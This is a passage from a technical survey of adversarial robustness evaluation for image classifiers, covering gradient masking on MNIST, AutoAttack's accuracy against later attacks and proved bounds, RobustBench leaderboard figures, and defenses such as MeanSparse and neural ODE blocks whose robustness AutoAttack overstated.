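On CIFAR-10, extra cross-entropy runs hardly helped, but targeted runs did. On MNIST, four extra cross-entropy runs strengthened the attack by 1.17 points, while nine targeted runs did no better than a single cross-entropy run.

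Mądry and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2017. In their MNIST tests, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 PGD steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. With twenty restarts, those figures fell to 90.4% and 89.3%. They also noted that the losses from different starting points clustered "especially on CIFAR10", which suggests that they clustered less tightly on MNIST.

Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss. Their argument for targeted attacks depends on the network being nearly linear within the threat model, and they found that this MNIST network isn't. When the loss has many local maxima, a search can get stuck at a poor one whichever class it targets, so it makes more sense to use the computation for new starting points than for more target classes.

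They tested the idea on two more MNIST networks that they had trained themselves, one the same size as the Mądry network and one much smaller. The smaller one behaved more linearly. All runs had 1,000 steps:

| Network | Untargeted PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs per class | MultiTargeted, 180 runs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
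| Gowal, smaller | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The attacks in the first two columns use the same amount of computation. Untargeted PGD did better on the two larger networks, where MultiTargeted needed nine times the computation to roughly match it. On the smaller network, MultiTargeted did better with equal computation, as it had on CIFAR-10. The data and the budget were the same for all three networks, so MNIST itself can't be the whole explanation. The results suggest a link to linearity, but three networks are too few to establish it.

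Random search may do so well on MNIST partly because the images are small. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so 5,000 random patches explore it much more thoroughly. What the networks learn probably explains the rest.

### Thresholding filters

Mądry and colleagues looked inside their robust MNIST networks, which are small enough to inspect by eye. The first layer has 32 filters, but training had left only three of them in use, each with a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight can't detect an edge or a curve. It only rescales the image, and the ReLU that follows then sets low values to zero:

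$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

The network therefore works from three copies of the digit with the faint pixels removed, though nobody designed it to do so. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled that network on every test image.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for the network on the public leaderboard:

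$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7))$$

The thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 match the attacker's budget. The attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, but all three filters still output zero, so the change never gets through. This protection is real, since an attack without gradients can't get past it either. The attacker can also lower a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, which reduces the first filter's output from 0.42 to 0.24, but not to zero.

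At the gray pixels on the edges of the pen strokes, however, the gradient can miss changes that matter. If a pixel has a value of 0.2, the attacker may set it anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The three filters output zero and have no slope up to 0.3, but at 0.5 the first two output 0.12 and 0.27, which could considerably affect the later layers. The gradient at 0.2 doesn't reflect this, so PGD either leaves the pixel unchanged or follows any weak gradient through the other 29 filters, which may point the wrong way.

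A random start helps if it lands above the threshold. For this pixel, a uniform draw between 0 and 0.5 does so two times in five. If an adversarial example needed ten such pixels above their thresholds, and the gradient was no help with any of them, only about one start in 9,500 would put all ten there. Real images won't be this simple, but the example shows how hundreds of restarts could help a search when better steps help little.

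Square Attack always moves pixels straight to their limits, so the gray pixel jumps from 0 to 0.5 in one query and the flat stretch in between doesn't affect the attack. This seems the most likely reason for its lead, although no experiment here isolates the gray pixels.

Thresholding works because most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), forcing every pixel to 0 or 1 made an ordinary MNIST network about as robust as the Mądry network. The paper mentions no similarly simple trick for ImageNet. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes networks with thresholding filters built in before adversarial training. The filters greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values span the full range.

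*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined MNIST networks trained against several norms and found no consistent relation between how many of these filters a network had and whether it showed masking. Some networks with more of them were more robust to attacks that use no gradients.

### Severe masking in other norms

Tramèr and Boneh did not think thresholding hurt PGD within the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels start near 0 or 1, so the filters stay either on or off throughout the threat model. The loss is then "smooth, albeit flat", and PGD can increase it. They trained their own copy of the network and attacked 1,000 images. Accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under an attack that uses only the predicted class.

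That comparison would have exposed severe masking, but the gradient-free attack was too weak to expose mild masking. Square Attack, released later that year, did find examples that PGD usually missed. Tramèr and Boneh were right about most pixels, and the few exceptions may be enough to explain a gap of two points.

Their main concern was ℓ2 attacks, where the problem is much worse. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker can turn four black pixels fully white, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. That crosses both thresholds. But every black pixel starts on the flat stretch, so the gradient doesn't indicate which four to choose. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect on the Mądry network:

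| ℓ2 budget | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The network had almost no ℓ2 robustness at a budget of 3.0, although Mądry and colleagues had tested it with PGD and concluded that it was still quite accurate at 4.5. Their evaluation was badly wrong, but this was not a failure of the training, which covered only ℓ∞ changes.

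Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against gradient attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms at once. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.) These networks learned the same thresholds and masked their gradients for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The better of the two networks kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, but 59.7% under an attack that doesn't use gradients and 52.4% against all the attacks in all three norms combined. Tramèr and Boneh took this as evidence that training against a strong gradient attack can reward masking.

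Training doesn't always produce masking, though, even when masking would raise accuracy under the training attack. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks kept 74.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, while the ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% purely by masking. The ℓ2-trained network could therefore have scored higher by learning the thresholds, but it learned a solution that kept 71.8% accuracy under all the ℓ2 attacks combined, compared with 11.3% for the masked network.

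### PGD with a larger budget

Square Attack found nothing on the Mądry network that was out of reach for ℓ∞ PGD. The record for this network, with the number of gradient steps or queries allowed per image, runs as follows:

| Attack | Steps or queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 runs of 100 steps (reported figure) | 5,000 | 89.62% |
| The same, with better settings | 5,000 | 89.03% |
| Square Attack, one run, as in AutoAttack | 5,000 | 88.56% |
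| PGD, 180 runs of 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 88.49% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | 1,000,000 | 88.25% |
| PGD, 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |
| PGD from diversified starts, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 | 88.13% |

Gowal and colleagues had lowered the network's accuracy under attack to 88.21% in 2019, before AutoAttack existed. All their attacks combined lowered it to 88.18%, so AutoAttack's 88.50% was never the lowest figure for this network. AutoAttack's advantage was that it needed less computation. PGD with 180 runs came within seven images of Square Attack's single run, but it needed 72 times as many passes through the network.

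With a million or more steps or queries, the two methods' results differed by four images. The methods search in completely different ways, so the similar results suggest that few easily found adversarial examples remain.

The last row comes from *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020). Random noise in the pixels often changes a network's output very little, so many random starts are nearly equivalent. The paper's method picks a random direction for the logits, takes two gradient steps to push them that way, and starts PGD from there. With 20 restarts, it lowered the CIFAR-10 Mądry network's accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45%, but the MNIST network's only from 90.31% to 90.21%.

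Tashiro and colleagues suspect that the method helps more on networks with more non-linear layers. Thresholding could also explain the difference on MNIST, because the two opening steps follow gradients too and so are no better than PGD at getting past regions where the loss is flat. The record figure on MNIST seems to come more from the thousand long runs than from the variety of their starting points.

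### How serious is it?

This is a mild case of gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two MNIST defenses that penalize large or widely differing logits. One run of PGD left them with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy, and 10,000 restarts lowered that to 4.1% and 5.0%. On the Mądry network, one run of APGD left accuracy only 2.4 points above the lowest known figure. AutoAttack lowered the network's reported accuracy by 1.1 points, and the longest searches lowered it by 1.5.

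PGD training can therefore produce some masking even when it works as intended. The usual warning sign, a large gap between the results for cross-entropy and targeted DLR, exposed most of the broken CIFAR-10 defenses but would not have revealed the masking here. The two losses gave exactly the same figure on this network. On the Jang network they differed by half a point, and Square Attack then lowered robust accuracy by another 5.6 points.

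Croce and Hein don't give a combined score for the three gradient attacks alone, but on the Mądry network it must lie between 88.50% and 90.57%. Five runs of APGD on cross-entropy reached 89.40%, so a gradient-only ensemble would probably have scored close to the reported 89.62% and seemed to confirm that figure.

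## How close is AutoAttack's figure to the true robust accuracy?

Nobody can compute the true robust accuracy of a large network, but researchers can bound it. Attacks give an upper bound, which stronger attacks lower, and a mathematical proof, where one exists, gives a lower bound. On ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, later attacks have mostly lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 percentage points, but there is much less evidence for the lower bound.

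### RobustBench and its two columns

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to test every network the same way. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitter's result. They accept only networks that always give the same output for the same image, generally have usable gradients, and don't run an optimization loop while classifying. Defenses that break these rules often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

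The RobustBench leaderboard lists a "best known" figure beside each AutoAttack figure. It is the lowest accuracy that AutoAttack or any other reported evaluation has reached, and anyone may submit a stronger attack. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from early April 2026, the two figures are identical for 83 of 99 networks. Another eleven differ by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, with the largest drop from 58.63% to 58.50%. All eleven come from three papers whose researchers added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack in their own tests. The other five networks have unusual components and differ by more. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the figures are identical for 34 of 38 networks.

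Matching columns are weaker evidence than they look, because the second column changes only when someone reports a lower result and the maintainers add it. Both columns list 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, although Gowal and colleagues had reduced its accuracy to 44.03% in 2019. Both list 59.64% for GAIRAT, although a 2022 paper reported 59.18%. Studies that attacked many of these networks with new methods are better evidence.

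### Ensembles that a program puts together

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by judgment. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, a method that automates the choice. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step.

Suppose attack A breaks 480 of 1,000 images in 32 steps, and attack B breaks 520 in 63 steps. A breaks 15 images per step and B about 8, so the program adds A first. If B would then break 45 of the images that A missed, while a longer run of A would break only 10 more in the same number of steps, the program adds B next. It stops when no candidate breaks another image or when the total would pass 1,000 steps.

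Liu and colleagues prove that, for any number of steps it uses, AutoAE breaks at least 63% as many images as the best ensemble one could build from the same candidates. This holds for the images and the network used to build the ensemble. The test results matter more than this guarantee, which does not cover adversarial examples that all the candidates miss and is far too loose to resolve differences of a tenth of a point.

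The candidate ℓ∞ attacks were FAB, MultiTargeted, two versions of APGD and an attack on Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Liu and colleagues built the ensemble using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the Engstrom network, which was by then well down the leaderboard, to see whether an ensemble built on an old network would work on newer ones. The ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 networks they tested in this norm, by 0.01 to 0.17 points on 19 of them and by 0.46 points on GAIRAT.

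GAIRAT's extra loss turns its listed lead of 0.11 points over Carmon and colleagues' network into a deficit of 0.20.

An earlier method, Composite Adversarial Attack by Mao and colleagues (2021), runs attacks in a chain, each starting from the image the previous one produced. For each defense, an evolutionary search looks for a chain that fools the network on many images in few steps. Liu and colleagues give the method's ℓ∞ results for nine CIFAR-10 networks. Its robust accuracy figures were at most 0.15 points below AutoAttack's, and on one network its figure was 0.01 points higher.

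AutoAE lowered the figures more on five older ImageNet networks, by 0.18 to 1.44 points. The largest drop was for Wong, Rice and Kolter's network, which was trained against a one-step attack. AutoAttack's error may therefore be larger on ImageNet, at least for older networks. Against ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10, 11 of 15 figures stayed the same and three fell by 0.10 points or less. The last, for an early-stopped network by Rice and colleagues, fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. That drop is so much larger than the others that somebody should check it.

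Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the CIFAR-10 network that then led the leaderboard, and they report that it lowered robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE's general ensemble. If it really broke another 2,000 images, AutoAttack's figure for this network is at least 20 points too high, since each adversarial example is proof that the network fails on that image. But the ensemble consists of four familiar attacks totalling 664 steps, and a later test with 17 attacks, including close relatives of all four, left the same network at 66.52%. An error in the experiment or the write-up seems much more likely than a 20-point gap that everyone else missed.

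### A stronger single attack

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, worked on the loss. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) maximizes

$$L = p_{\max} - p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. This is the margin that GAMA uses, without GAMA's extra term. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

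$$\nabla_x L = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient weighted by $p_y$, which pushes the image away from the correct class but not toward any particular wrong class. The second term pushes it toward the leading wrong class. When the correct class has probability 0.60 and the leading wrong class has 0.20, the first term has three times the weight of the second. At 0.42 and 0.40, the weights are almost equal. The attack therefore searches broadly at first and concentrates on one class as the image nears the decision boundary.

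PMA also uses the two stages of Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack, with 25 steps on one of the loss's two terms and then 75 on the whole loss. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a single 100-step run took about 3% of AutoAttack's time and gave robust accuracies within 0.21 percentage points of AutoAttack's, slightly lower on two of the networks.

Xie and colleagues then paired PMA with targeted APGD, which succeeded on the most images that PMA had missed. The pair, called PMA+, gave robust accuracy figures 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 networks they tested, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and took a quarter of the time. On the eleven ImageNet networks, which were more robust than those Liu and colleagues attacked, the largest difference was only 0.09 points.

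Their most thorough test combined PMA with 16 other attacks. On the nine adversarially trained networks, the 17 attacks together gave a robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure, or 7 to 18 images in 10,000. The difference was 0.99 points for a tenth model, which mixes the outputs of two networks. For the network by Peng and colleagues, the first seven attacks brought robust accuracy down to 71.00%, and the last ten did not lower it further.

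Some of these differences are so small that rerunning AutoAttack could produce them. Xie and colleagues measured 71.10% for Peng's network with AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists 71.07%. Across the ten CIFAR-10 models, their AutoAttack figures differ from the leaderboard's by up to 0.04 percentage points. An attack that breaks one or two more images still improves the upper bound, but AutoAttack might have found the same adversarial examples from another random start.

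The table compares the gains on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The networks differ from row to row, so small differences between the rows don't show which attack is strongest.

| Attack | Networks | Points taken off AutoAttack's figure | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Adversarial Attack | 9 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.02 |
| AutoAE | 20 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 0.055 |
| PMA+ | 9 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.06 |
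| PMA and 16 others | 9 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.10 |

Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if a new attack without tunable settings consistently did better on many models with a similar amount of computation. PMA+ seems close to meeting that condition on ordinary robust networks, yet the leaderboard still ranked networks using AutoAttack in April 2026. One argument for keeping AutoAttack is that PMA+ has no gradient-free part, so it could miss the gradient masking that Square Attack exposes. A difference of a few hundredths of a point would also hardly justify retesting every network.

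### Faster ways to the same answer

Much of the later work has made attacks faster. AutoAttack targets the wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by Melamed and colleagues, ranks the classes differently, on the assumption that the network is almost linear over the distances an attack covers.

On a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient. FAB estimates distance the same way. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct class by 2 and the absolute values in the gradient add up to 100, so its boundary is 0.020 away. A second class trails by 3, but its gradient adds up to 250, so its boundary is only 0.012 away. Under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, an attack can reach the second class but not the first, so ranking by logits puts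 them in the wrong order.

On ImageNet, MALT ran five times faster than AutoAttack and broke every image that AutoAttack had broken, plus some others. However, it barely changes the robust accuracy figures. According to RobustBench, it lowered one CIFAR-100 network's figure from 42.67% to 42.66% and another's from 38.83% to 38.77%, a total difference of seven images.

Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) is also designed mainly for speed. According to Xie and colleagues, it learns which starting directions work and discards some images during the attack. When they limited it to 100 steps, it was weaker than PMA on all seven CIFAR-10 models they compared. That limit may not suit an attack designed to shift computation between images.

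Faster attacks help indirectly, because an evaluator who saves most of the computing time can test more images, networks or budgets. They also provide some evidence about how accurate AutoAttack's figure is, since MALT and PMA choose directions differently from AutoAttack but break nearly the same images.

### How far attackers agree

*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 contest in which more than 1,600 teams tried to find stronger attacks on adversarially trained networks. Attacks were limited to an average of 100 gradient computations per image. The final round used 15 networks whose identity the teams didn't know, with 10,000 images for each dataset.

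The six best attacks, from six teams using different methods, made the networks misclassify between 50.89% and 51.10% of the images. The winners shortened their steps during each run and stopped attacking images that seemed very unlikely to be misclassified. The second-placed team first tried a few targeted steps on each network. If these lowered accuracy sharply, it used targeted losses for the remaining steps. Otherwise, it used an untargeted loss.

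In the third-placed team's tests, about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, leaving about 10% for the teams to compete over. To save time, the team first attacked each image with a larger budget, for example twice the permitted one, and dropped the image if even that failed. It estimated that this rule wrongly discarded only about one image in 10,000. If so, judging by these attacks, many of the images that survive attack are well clear of the decision boundary, and a slightly better attack would not break them.

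Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared the attacks more systematically. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks with at most 2,000 passes per image and recorded the smallest change that each one needed to fool the network. Taking the best result for every image gave them a combined attack, which they used as a stand-in for the unknown optimum. An attack's score on one network is

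$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack breaks every image. $A$ is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget, and $A^*$ is the same area for the combined attack. Suppose ρ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1, $A$ is 0.0315 and $A^*$ is 0.0300. The score is then 0.0585/0.0600, or 97.5%, and the attack overstates robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points over budgets from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$.

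On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD 97.5%, averaged over five networks, while the next attack scored 94.6%. AutoAttack's main components therefore still scored highest, but no single attack matched the combination, which is a good reason to use an ensemble. These scores don't directly give AutoAttack's error at 8/255, because they cover many budgets and include an undefended network and one that masks its gradients.

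Cinà and colleagues also found that the same attack can perform very differently depending on the code that implements it. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97.0% with one library's code and 39.1% with the original code, possibly because the two use different losses by default. However, they had adapted APGD to search for the smallest change, which is not how AutoAttack uses it.

The agreement is impressive, but it comes mostly from related methods. All 17 attacks in Xie and colleagues' test follow gradients, as do AutoAE's candidates and every attack in AttackBench. If two unrelated attacks each missed 10% of the breakable images at random, only 1% would escape both. Attacks that maximize similar losses tend to miss the same images, so a seventeenth may reveal little about the breakable images that the first sixteen missed. Square Attack is the main independent check in this evidence, but it is weak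 on CIFAR-10. The feature scattering defense once withstood a hundred restarts, transferred images and SPSA, and each result seemed to confirm the others.

### Two networks with proofs

For a few networks, a proof limits how much all the attacks together could have missed. Zhang and colleagues trained networks whose robustness they could partly prove:

| Network | AutoAttack | Proved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
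| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 32.64% | 32.24% | 0.40 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.96% | 93.32% | 0.64 |

The true robust accuracy on these test images lies between the two figures in each row. The CIFAR-10 network classified 4,473 unaltered images (44.73%) correctly, and AutoAttack broke 1,209 of them. At most 40 more can have adversarial examples, so AutoAttack broke at least 1,209 of 1,249 breakable images, or 97%. The share could be 100%, since a failed proof of robustness doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

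Square Attack matters to this result on MNIST. Targeted APGD alone left the network at 94.88% robust accuracy, 1.56 points above the proved figure. The full ensemble closed well over half of that gap.

PGD-trained networks may not have a similar gap, because these proofs depend on how the network was trained. A simple way to prove robustness is to replace each pixel value with the range of values the attacker may choose, then work out the range of every later value in the network. If the correct class's lowest possible logit is above every other class's highest, no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

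The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units copy the same pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the range calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers the excess width accumulates until the ranges of the logits overlap for almost every image, even if the network is robust.

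Zhang and colleagues included bounds of this kind in training, so their network was trained to keep them tight. The CIFAR-10 network has only five layers and misclassifies more than half of unaltered images. A network that is easy to analyze in this way is probably also easy to attack, because its output changes predictably within the threat model. The 0.40-point gap may therefore make AutoAttack look more accurate than it is on networks that are harder to attack.

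Croce and colleagues leave proved lower bounds off the leaderboard because these often severely understate robustness, particularly for networks that weren't trained to be provably robust. Exact methods don't scale to the large PGD-trained networks near the top of the ranking, so the upper bound is usually the only one available for them. The proofs show that AutoAttack's figure can be within half a percentage point of the true robust accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network, but they don't establish that it is as close on a network 20 times as deep.

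### The choice of images matters more

AutoAttack's figure describes a particular set of test images, and a different set would give a different result. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survives, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error from sampling test images is 0.50 percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which has 44.04% robust accuracy on 10,000 images under AutoAttack. For an ImageNet network with 28% on 1,000 images, it is 1.4 points. Later attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly lower AutoAttack's figure by about 0.01 to 0.17 points, which is at most a third of the standard error for Mądry and colleagues' network.

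Liu and colleagues ran the same ensemble on the usual 5,000 ImageNet images and then on all 50,000. With the larger sample, the robust accuracy of the five networks changed by 0.15 to 0.45 points, falling for four and rising for one. The standard error for 5,000 images at these accuracies is between 0.6 and 0.7 points, so shifts of this size are expected.

Small samples remain common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. With a sample that small, choosing the strongest ensemble available over AutoAttack would make little difference.

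Comparisons between networks are somewhat safer when both are tested on the same images, because an image that is easy or hard for both doesn't affect the difference. On RobustBench, Peng's network leads one by Wang and colleagues (2023) by 0.38 points, or 38 images. If the two networks differed on 600 images, the standard error of the lead would be about √600, or 24 images. The lead would then be about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not firm. The lead is similar under Xie and colleagues' 17 attacks, at 0.44 points, so a weakness in AutoAttack is unlikely to explain it.

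Estimates of sampling error also apply only if new images resemble the old ones. Xie and colleagues tested five leading ImageNet networks on a million pictures collected from the web with their captions. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. By this measure, robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet to below 19% on the new pictures, and the networks' ranking changed.

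AutoAttack would have taken months on the full collection, so it was run on only 10,000 of the pictures, where its figures were 0.1 to 0.8 points below PMA's. Since the two attacks still roughly agreed, the drop of 40 points came from the pictures. Many of them probably show things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, which would leave the networks unsure of their predictions and make those predictions easy to change. The test shows that a precise figure for one dataset is a poor guide to robust accuracy on another, though it doesn't show that ImageNet robust accuracy is wrong by 40 points.

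### Where the leaderboard stands

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the April 2026 copy is by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained it adversarially with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which is also its best-known figure. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the best figure has risen by nearly 30 points since 2017, and accuracy on unaltered images has risen by 6.5 points.

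Errors as large as those later attacks have found would barely affect this comparison. If the 17 attacks lowered the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network as much as they lowered that of the nine similar networks, it would be between 73.5% and 73.7%. To erase its lead, an attack would have to make it misclassify almost 3,000 more of the 10,000 test images without lowering the older network's accuracy.

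The top of the ranking is no longer changing quickly, though, and none of the 99 entries comes from a paper later than 2024. The next network of the same kind as Bartoldson's scores 71.59%, followed by Peng's at 71.07% and Wang's at 70.69%.

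## When does AutoAttack still overstate robustness?

AutoAttack's largest known errors are on networks with unusual parts. Most of these were ordinary adversarially trained networks until researchers added a component meant to make them more robust. RobustBench lists the following cases, with CIFAR-10 images unless the table says otherwise:

| Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Overstated by at least | Base network under AutoAttack |
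|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson's network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on Peng's network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on Wang's network, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 2.53 | 42.67% |
| Differential-equation block on Rebuffi's network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | 66.58% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | none |

Under AutoAttack, the four additions seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under stronger attacks, these gains disappeared, and all four networks did 0.4 to 2.4 points worse than their base networks. The base networks' accuracies are also upper bounds, so the smallest of these losses could disappear with more testing.

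### An operator that blocks small changes

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has finished adversarial training and leave its weights alone. They insert an extra operator before each activation function. For each channel of internal values, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operator then changes every value $a$ to

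$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.25, a value of 0.20 becomes 0, while 0.30 stays at 0.30. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. Accuracy on unaltered images indeed fell only from 93.68% to 93.63% on Bartoldson's network.

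The output is flat inside the band, so its derivative there is zero and no gradient passes back through values in the band. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 20% of them would fall in the band when α is 0.25. This happens again at every activation function. The attack still gets a gradient through the remaining values, but it is incomplete.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operator masks gradients, and they ran two checks on a small PGD-trained network. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the operator raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%, which they took as a sign of real robustness. But APGD had already lowered accuracy to 49.12% without the operator and 50.37% with it. Square Attack missed many of the adversarial examples that APGD found, so it can't show whether a gain of one or two points is real.

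They also designed an adaptive attack that maximized cross-entropy while penalizing changes to the values the operator would block. It left 53.56% accuracy with the operator and 51.56% without it, so the operator still seemed to add two points. But the penalty steers the search away from the blocked values, and an attacker might do better by pushing those values out of the band. The attack was also too weak for this test, since APGD left accuracy 2.4 points lower than it did on the network without the operator.

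The choice of α may have made matters worse. Amini and colleagues tried several values and looked for high accuracy under APGD with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, which favors masking as much as robustness.

### Changing only the backward pass

The remedy is the method that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding, called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A network is a chain of layers,

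$$f(x) = f_n(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

and computing its gradient means multiplying the layers' derivatives together. If one layer $f_i$ has a zero or undefined derivative, the attacker picks a smooth function $g$ that behaves similarly. The attacker runs the image forward through the real $f_i$, then uses the derivative of $g$ on the way back. Predictions always come from the real network, so any adversarial example found this way is genuine. A poor choice of $g$ only makes the attack weaker.

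For MeanSparse, an obvious stand-in is $g(a) = a$, because the operator never moves a value by more than ασ. Suppose a value is 0.20, its band ends at 0.25, and a higher value would help the attacker. The real derivative is zero, so the attack doesn't raise the value. The stand-in's derivative is 1, so the attack does raise it. The output stays at 0 as the value rises to 0.25, and is 0.30 once the value reaches 0.30.

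RobustBench's lower figures for all three MeanSparse networks come from APGD with BPDA, run with both APGD losses. The jump at the edge of the band may also explain why these networks scored below their base networks. When a value moves from 0.25 to 0.26, the operator's output changes by 0.26, so a tiny change in one layer can become a much larger one in the next.

The operator hides only part of the gradient, which is probably why AutoAttack overstated robustness by just two or three points. When Amini and colleagues added the operator to a network without adversarial training, APGD still reduced accuracy to 0.01% or less at the usual budget.

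### A differential equation before the last layer

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, insert a different kind of component. An ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features $z(0)$. These features then change over time according to a learned differential equation,

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

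and the last layer classifies the result $z(T)$. Training encourages the features of each class to start near a stable equilibrium, a point to which the solution returns after a small push. A small disturbance should then die out before it reaches the last layer.

As a one-dimensional example, the equation $dz/dt = z - z^3$ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. By time 5, features that start at 0.5 and 0.1 are both within 0.003 of 1, and one that starts at −0.1 is within 0.003 of −1. Near a start of 0.5, a small change in the starting point shrinks to less than a thousandth of its size by the end. The gradient there is almost zero, but moving the feature from 0.5 to −0.1 still flips the prediction.

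A small gradient doesn't weaken an ℓ∞ attack if its signs are accurate. But the computer solves the equation only approximately, and errors that would normally not matter can be larger than derivatives this small. Features can also shrink at different rates, which distorts the direction of the combined gradient.

Kang and colleagues' own results contain a warning. They added the block to a TRADES network and ran each of AutoAttack's attacks:

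| Attack | TRADES alone | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Adding the block to TRADES raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points under the gradient attacks but by only 3 under Square Attack. Square Attack was the weakest attack on TRADES without the block and the strongest single attack with it.

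Another experiment varied the time $T$ on a CIFAR-100 network, using ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.33% at $T = 6$ and 78.80% at $T = 8$. Real robustness seems unlikely to appear that suddenly. A failure of the attacks is much easier to explain, since the gradient in the one-dimensional example shrinks exponentially with $T$.

### Why transferred images worked

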